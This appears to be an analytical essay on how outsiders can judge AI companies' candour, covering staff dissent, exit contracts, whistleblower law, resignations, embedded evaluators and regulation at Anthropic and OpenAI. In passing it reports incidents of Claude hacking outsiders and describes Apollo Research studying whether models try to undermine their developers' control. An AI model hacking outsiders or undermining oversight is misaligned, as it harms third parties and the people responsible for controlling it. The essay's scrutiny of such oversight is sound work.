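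His memoir also contains evidence that the openness was real. He recalls that the leadership was "very responsive to criticism". After a surprise sushi dinner at the office, one co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone and said he would have preferred rice and beans. Avasare's story of the employee who challenged Amodei in his own notebook suggests that staff were still openly criticizing leaders in 2026. But neither account mentions a major decision that changed because of such criticism.

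Other staff have shown confidence through their actions. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, left for a smaller company in July 2025 and returned about two weeks later. He has said he missed the mission. Because he knew the company well and had an alternative, his return is better evidence of confidence than a compliment in an interview. However, it is stronger evidence of the mission's appeal than of the leaders' candor.

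Vendrov strongly warns readers about the limits of his account. He wrote down very little at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than exact words, and changed some identifying details. He overrepresents emotionally intense moments, partly because he could describe them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He also says he knows very little about what is happening at Anthropic now. He had arrived a little burned out from his own start-up, so he might have felt some of the same unhappiness in any demanding job.

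The memoir is therefore good evidence that a thoughtful employee could hear open debate and still set aside doubts he never resolved, but it can't show how common this was. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) argues that Anthropic seeks power as long as it can still look good. He doesn't accuse its people of faking. He thinks they want to look good to themselves and one another, that the company has made serious sacrifices, and that many individuals sincerely pursue the good. If he is right, interviewing more employees would reveal more sincerity but wouldn't settle whether the company is on the right course.

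### Checking leaders' claims from the inside

Employees can follow O'Neill's advice by checking claims that would embarrass a leader if they turned out to be true, or false. In an October 2026 exchange, for example, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of criticisms of Anthropic. One concerned a letter in which the company told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

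Amodei replied publicly and at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better and listed costly steps it had taken for safety, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other legitimate reasons. He calls its safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate.

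Staff who investigated the hacking incidents can judge the letter much better than he can. They know what the company had found by the day it wrote to Congress, and whether its leaders described the incidents differently at internal meetings. The leaders' later correction would count in their favour if new evidence had changed their minds, but it would repair only part of the damage if they had known months earlier that the explanation was misleading.

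An employee could keep a private list of leaders' claims, if the company's confidentiality rules allow it, recording the date, what the leader said and what turned out to be true. Even thirty correct launch dates would be weak evidence of a leader's honesty compared with three accurate reports of bad news, given before anyone else could have revealed it.

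## Checking that staff can disagree, leave and speak publicly

An employee who has noted three false statements by her chief executive can't do much with the list if she would lose her job or her shares for showing it to anyone. Outsiders may hear that a leader speaks frankly to staff and that nobody has contradicted him. That should reassure them only to the extent that staff could have contradicted him safely.

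Suppose a leader tells staff that a model passed its safety tests, and 20 people know whether it did. If the claim is false and each of them has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. Silence should therefore raise an outsider's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 89%. If speaking up would cost each of them most of their savings, and each person's chance of doing it fell to 0.5% as a result, the same silence should raise the outsider's confidence to only about 53%.

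### What to ask

1. Ask for a blank copy of the contract that people sign when they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Check how long it lasts, what people get for signing it and whether they may say that it exists.
2. Find out what happens to vested shares, which are those an employee has already earned. The company shouldn't be able to cancel them. A private company also shouldn't be able to shut critics out of the occasional sales in which staff turn their shares into cash.
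3. Ask who receives an internal report, whether it can be anonymous and when the sender gets an answer. It's no use if the report goes to the manager it complains about.
4. Look at what became of people who objected. A dismissal is easy to spot, but a researcher can also lose computing power or interesting work.
5. Ask whether an employee can reach a director without going through the chief executive. At Anthropic, a trustee would do as well.
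6. Ask for an objection that changed a decision, with the date. If nobody can think of one from the past year, the staff may have stopped trying.

A job candidate is in the best position to ask, because the company wants to hire her and she hasn't signed anything yet. Former employees can often answer the fourth and sixth questions better than a recruiter.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that they could not sell on any exchange. In early 2024, people who left received an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention the agreement. If they refused to sign, OpenAI's documents let it cancel equity they had already earned. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could see that few former employees criticised OpenAI but could not tell why.

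- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned and would not sign. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.
- 17 May: Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox, an online magazine, days after Sutskever and Leike had left.
- 18 May: Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and said he "did not know this was happening".
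- 22 May: Vox reported on company documents that carried the signatures of Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide power to cancel staff equity.
- 23 May: OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement terms unless these bound both sides, and dropped the terms from its standard exit papers.

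Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the clause, but he may not have read it, because chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers hand them. Somebody at OpenAI knew the clause well, though, because Vox reported that departing employees who hesitated got a short deadline and a reminder that their equity was at stake. Either OpenAI's leaders knew about these threats, or the company made them without the leaders' knowledge. The second explanation reflects better on Altman, but it would do little to reassure an employee who relied on him to know what was going on.

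He may well have been right that OpenAI never took back any vested equity, but the threat to do so could work without being carried out.

### Anthropic's own agreements

Anthropic's past non-disparagement agreements became public through Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and had not signed one. On 30 June 2024 he wrote there, citing private information, that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements they could not mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days. He said the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had since decided that the practice conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic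 would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

These terms were much milder than OpenAI's, because someone who refused them risked losing only severance pay. But outsiders still couldn't tell a contented former employee from one who had agreed to keep quiet. Anthropic deserves some credit for starting the change before Habryka wrote, though it did so about two weeks after the OpenAI scandal broke and explained itself publicly only when he raised the matter.

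The promise also covered only safety concerns, so a former employee who thought Anthropic had misled its investors would have to decide whether that counted as one before saying anything.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The promise is easy to test because a single contract could prove it false. A candidate can check whether the promise is in the current version of the policy and compare it with the contract they are offered.

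### What the law protects

The governor of California approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and the law has applied since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting certain dangers, or using contracts to prevent such reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these provisions extend an older California law covering every industry and help enforce SB 53's transparency rules.

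| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| California's general law | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of the law | Government agencies, managers |
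| Federal securities rules | Staff of listed and private companies | Suspected securities violations | The SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | People who develop or deploy AI | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, serious dangers | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and its officers and directors quarterly summaries. Employees therefore have a way to reach the board, at least on paper. The official digest, as reproduced by CalMatters, adds that someone who successfully sues over a violation can recover attorney's fees. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized yearly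 totals of the reports his office receives.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights but, as her title indicates, finds the law's protections inadequate overall. The law sets a high threshold of catastrophic risk, which Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, summarises as a risk that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage. A fault likely to injure ten people falls well below that threshold, as do most cases of bias, fraud or harm to a single user.

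A researcher who trains models might want to warn the public, rather than an official, that her company is moving recklessly fast. Assessing safety incidents isn't part of her job, and her company has broken no law. Each of these three facts would probably exclude her from SB 53's protection. Contractors would probably be excluded too, because the law refers to employees.

The federal bill would help some of them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with supporters from both parties, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows it still in committee in June 2026 and explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

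Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups backed the bill, and argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add an explicit ban on using such agreements to discourage reports. It also wants protection for people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

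Securities rules forbid any company, listed or not, from impeding someone who wants to report a suspected securities violation to the SEC. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employee agreements did this. Since Anthropic listed its shares, federal law has also protected its employees if they report suspected securities fraud to a manager. But a dangerous model is not a securities violation unless the company has misled investors about it.

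British law protects workers more broadly in one respect, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London. It covers reports of a danger to anyone's health or safety, with no threshold of 50 lives, and voids contract terms that would prevent such reports. Under strict conditions, it can also protect workers who go to the press.

A company's own whistleblowing policy can go further than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven leading developers the following summer, OpenAI was the only one to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Readers should check whether such a policy covers contractors and former staff, and whether it protects people who raise a concern honestly but turn out to be wrong.

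### The statement on pacing AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports more than 1,300 signers.

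Signing was not a revolt, since Dario Amodei signed too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A company could not easily punish an employee for agreeing with its leaders. The signers also gave up very little, because they asked the government for help and did not ask their own employers to stop anything. A slowdown that applied to every company might even benefit the leading ones, since they would keep their positions.

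Many signers could see how quickly AI was taking over research work, so the statement is good evidence that people close to the technology are worried about its speed, but weak evidence that they can safely disagree with their leaders. The personal comments are more useful because people chose their own words. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own, and said companies must coordinate to slow down.

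### Dissent that Axios reported

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, gives some of the examples requested in the sixth question. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Brockman also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

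OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the debate but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies. The company and its staff both have a reason to claim the credit. Curi adds that political backlash had also pushed executives to adapt, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the staff achieved.

These researchers are also unusually well protected, because their bosses are afraid of losing them to other companies, which have offered the most sought-after researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A recruiter or junior engineer who objected might be treated very differently.

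On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Companies have to protect their secrets, and the firings may have been an ordinary example of that. They would look worse if the three had leaked safety problems after raising them internally, or if colleagues who leaked flattering news had kept their jobs.

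*Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) reports what more than two dozen people said in November. They said many employees at both companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous, so they had little fame to gain from talking, and they knew about internal debates the public could not see. But readers cannot check what each of them worked on, and two dozen is a tiny share of the thousands who work at these companies.

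Neither company told Mills that its staff had nothing to worry about. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the early stage of training models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to race, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

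Coxon could compare the two companies and had seen how their models behaved, but he had less experience of Anthropic than "three years" might suggest. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked there for only four months. Some critics put it at less, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. More importantly, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. His account is therefore evidence of pressure inside the company rather than of any particular wrongdoing.

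He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which is evidence that he was sincere. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could have gained by hurting a rival. But he also attacked OpenAI and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably have lowered the value of both companies. He may also have gained from the publicity, since the posts made him famous within a day and by November he was addressing protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

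The response from people still working at Anthropic is better evidence than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI pursue what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Samuel Marks, another team leader, also supported Coxon. Both knew much more about Anthropic's safety work than Coxon did, and they embarrassed their employer weeks before a share sale. Their estimates of the danger are still personal judgements.

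Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays a New York Times report on Anthropic's internal chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what staff had all been saying, and another was glad he had. Staff were debating openly inside the company, but some of them thought the public needed to hear the debate too.

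Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked it to for the article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Four days after the resignation, Amodei publicly argued that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* reports. The next day he told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

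This was a generous way to treat a critic, though paddo points out that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon was open to a ban, while Amodei wanted to slow down without halting training. Agreeing with Coxon required little of Amodei by itself. The delay to Anthropic's next training run that followed in November was a more substantial response, although nobody outside the company can say how much Coxon influenced it.

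### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training AI to use computers and later led an internal infrastructure team. He left about three months before he published Zarkesh (2026), *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, on 26 November. By then, he no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

After nearly two years there, he knew the company much better than Coxon did. He writes that he believes Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for embedding outside evaluators and delaying its training run. He objects to what good intentions can justify, and accuses nobody of lying. If Anthropic's people think rivals are less responsible, staying ahead seems like the altruistic choice, and almost any compromise that keeps the company ahead becomes easier to defend. They also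 have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, since otherwise they would have to question their own work.

Zarkesh says he didn't see how far this had affected his own thinking until he left. If he's right, a company could let its staff say anything they liked and still hear too little disagreement. But people who leave want to feel that they made the right decision. He had also spent those three months talking to employees at other AI companies, safety researchers and journalists, and they may have given him new biases.

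He had probably earned many shares by the time he left, so unlike Coxon he may have risked some of his own money by criticising Anthropic just after it listed. Two days after his letter appeared, Nolan published similar criticism from other former employees. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. That is too general to answer Zarkesh's argument. A better reply would name a recent decision in which Anthropic knowingly let a rival get ahead.

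### What silence and protest can mean

"Not many people leave Anthropic," Zarkesh writes. This may be because they like working there and believe in the mission, but it may also be because leaving is expensive. Suppose an employee receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $3 million, or $9 million if the share price has tripled by then. She might stay another year despite serious doubts.

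A company can make it easier for staff to disagree, leave or speak publicly by letting their shares vest sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff must work for six months before any shares vest. One aim was to let them take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any shares. Coxon quit Anthropic before completing the six-month wait that applied there too.

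Anthropic's listing will again change how employees weigh leaving. On the first day of trading, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich employees would go. If hundreds of them leave once they can sell their shares, some will have been hiding doubts about the company, and others will have enough money to do something else. Their next jobs should help to distinguish the two groups, since someone who joins a rival AI company probably didn't leave out of fear of the industry.

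Protest is just as hard to read, and counting critics can put companies in the wrong order. Imagine two companies with 2,000 employees each:

| | Open company | Fearful company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees with serious doubts | 100 | 600 |
| Share of them who speak publicly | 50% | 2% |
| Public critics | 50 | 12 |

The open company has four times as many public critics as the other but only a sixth as many doubters, so a journalist who counted posts on X would probably write about the wrong company. But openness doesn't excuse whatever the critics are complaining about. Anthropic still needs a plan for controlling superintelligence, though it may deserve credit because Hubinger felt able to say that it had none.

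Staff sometimes protest in support of their leaders, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded Altman's return. It helps to ask what the protesters wanted, what they lost by protesting and what happened to them afterwards. Hubinger and Marks used their real names, so by September 2027 anyone should be able to find out whether they still lead their teams. It will be harder to learn whether those teams still get the computing power they need.

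## Getting outside confirmation of what a company says

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete.

In the public version of its risk report from the previous month, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It gave a fuller, private version to METR, the nonprofit evaluator. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from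 the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but readers might have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

METR could point this out only because it had seen both versions. Other outsiders have different kinds of access and depend on the company to different degrees.

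| Check | What the checker can see | Who pays | Who can end it | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal records, staff and sometimes models, within agreed limits | Often the evaluator's donors; the company supplies computing | The company | Conclusions, after the company's redactions |
| External auditor | Whatever the contract or law covers | The company | The company | Usually a short opinion |
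| Public scorecard | Published documents, sometimes companies' answers | Universities and charities | The researchers | Scores and the reasons for them |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers | The agency's leaders | Often nothing until it brings a case |
| Court | Documents relevant to the dispute | Each side pays its own lawyers | The judge, or both sides by settling | Filings and testimony that the judge does not seal |

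The people who can best examine unreleased models generally need the company's permission to do so. A company can't dismiss a university researcher or a judge, but the researcher sees much less and the judge may not get involved until years later.

### METR inside Anthropic

Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks.

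Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. He also thinks METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to turn down the audit.

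The terms are better than this criticism suggests, though they still leave access revocable. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data or model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

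Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. The two companies have had a business partnership since 2025, which raises the question of how Accenture meets the independence test.

METR's first major result from this deeper access came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed staff about fifteen times. That is about one evaluator for every 1,400 employees. METR took no payment but used free access to Claude, mostly to analyse data.

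It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have been surprising. In its main benchmark analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason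 is plausible, and the redactions may even be good for safety, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

Anthropic made a smaller but more troubling decision when it dropped METR's planned check of how the company split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's published accounts don't give this figure either, and an evaluator could have confirmed it without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The company may have had a practical reason for dropping the check, but it should state it.

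METR also warned that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism even when nobody pays it. One member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has published conclusions Anthropic would not have chosen. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

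In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed it. The threshold leaves room for judgement, so the filing may have been sincere, but investors now have a second opinion from a knowledgeable outsider.

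### OpenAI's narrower terms

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms make it possible to test Altman's promise, which OpenAI has not yet kept.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most powerful ones.

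The agreement also has some good features. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Its full findings, including those it cannot make public, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which can halt a release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules, which bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

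Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. If Apollo can't find the logs and OpenAI won't confirm her account, the public will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Employees will probably be careful about approaching the evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without OpenAI's pre-approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

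Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may do more for safety than a critical report would, but it does less to inform the public.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use. But a contract should limit the number of days, or the company could use the delay to postpone bad news until after a launch.

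### What scorecards measure

Researchers who score companies from public documents don't need the companies' permission, so they can compare many at once. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues studied the 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and research. They turned eight commitments into a detailed marking scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%.

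The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no qualifying public evidence, so those companies may still have guarded their models.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power used and the effects on users. The average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition also changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the lower average doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive.

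OpenAI came first in the study of commitments but only around the middle of the transparency index. Both results could be right, because the study and the index measured different things. Anyone who cites a score should therefore say what the points were given for.

A developer could test a model for two days, find a serious flaw, release the model anyway and publish the whole story. It would score higher on a transparency index than a developer that tested for 60 days, fixed the flaw and published nothing, though the second behaved much more responsibly. A high score shows that a company has given outsiders something to check, but not that anyone has checked it or liked what they found.

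Scorecards are still a quick way to find out what a company won't disclose. A journalist could send Anthropic the questions on which it scored zero. Comparing answers to the same question over several years is also useful, because a company that has stopped publishing something can explain why.

### What governments require

Laws now require some of this disclosure. Lawfare notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Both require larger frontier developers to publish a safety framework. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

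California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to rewrite a policy quietly, as critics feared Anthropic might. But each company writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easier by writing a vague or undemanding one.

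Fines are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York can impose up to the same amount for a first violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The embarrassment of an official finding would probably worry it more than the fine.

Unlike those two states, Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Anyone relying on the first audit should find out who chose the auditor, what the auditor tested and whether the public can read more than the conclusion.

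Federal commitments may produce auditors sooner. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. It is valuable that Google and SpaceX are included, because their group accounts reveal so little about their AI laboratories.

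Outsiders will easily see whether each company has named an auditor by the deadline, but they will need longer to learn whether the auditor may examine unreleased models and publish a critical finding. A listed company that dismisses its financial auditor must report this to the SEC within four business days, so investors at least know to ask why. The AI companies could promise to disclose the dismissal of an AI auditor just as quickly.

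The Federal Trade Commission, unlike an auditor, can demand documents that a company does not want to provide. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

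The FTC can act against deceptive statements to consumers, which makes it one of the few bodies able to compare a company's public safety claims with its internal records. The inquiry does not mean that either company has broken the law. Companies' documents normally stay confidential during an investigation, and the public may never see them if the agency closes the case. As in shareholder lawsuits, it would be easier to prove that a company deceived people by falsely claiming a model had passed a specific test than by using a general phrase like "safety first".

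### What a lawsuit forced OpenAI to show

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made far more of the company's internal history public than any filing has. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning their promise to run it as a charity. His lawyers obtained years of emails, private notes and sworn testimony. Sutskever's account of his 52-page memo about Altman came from this case.

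When OpenAI launched in 2015, it described itself as a nonprofit that did not need to make a financial return. In September 2017, Altman told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But that November, Brockman wrote in private notes that if they said they were committed to it and then became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". The notes show that at least one of OpenAI's leaders doubted the commitment, and understood how breaking it would look, before the company set up its for-profit in 2019.

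OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had taken lines out of context, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control. Emails from the time support the second claim. Each side in a lawsuit picks the excerpts that help it, so a single damaging sentence deserves some caution. But the other side in a lawsuit can publish the rest of the exchange, which rarely happens with a leak.

OpenAI won the case in May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted its finding. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise, so the documents are more useful than the verdict for judging the company's sincerity. But they became public more than eight years after Brockman wrote his notes, much too late to help anyone who had joined or donated because of the promise.

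### Figures that outsiders can analyse themselves

Outsiders can check a company's claims much more easily when it publishes data rather than conclusions. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its models' pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word or piece of code that comes next.

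For a single prediction, the formula is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the right answer)

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Researchers average this over a large amount of text the model hasn't seen, and OpenAI used its own code as that text.

METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This was surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI's post discussed faster progress, but other researchers didn't have to accept its interpretation. They could choose different starting dates and check whether the result still held.

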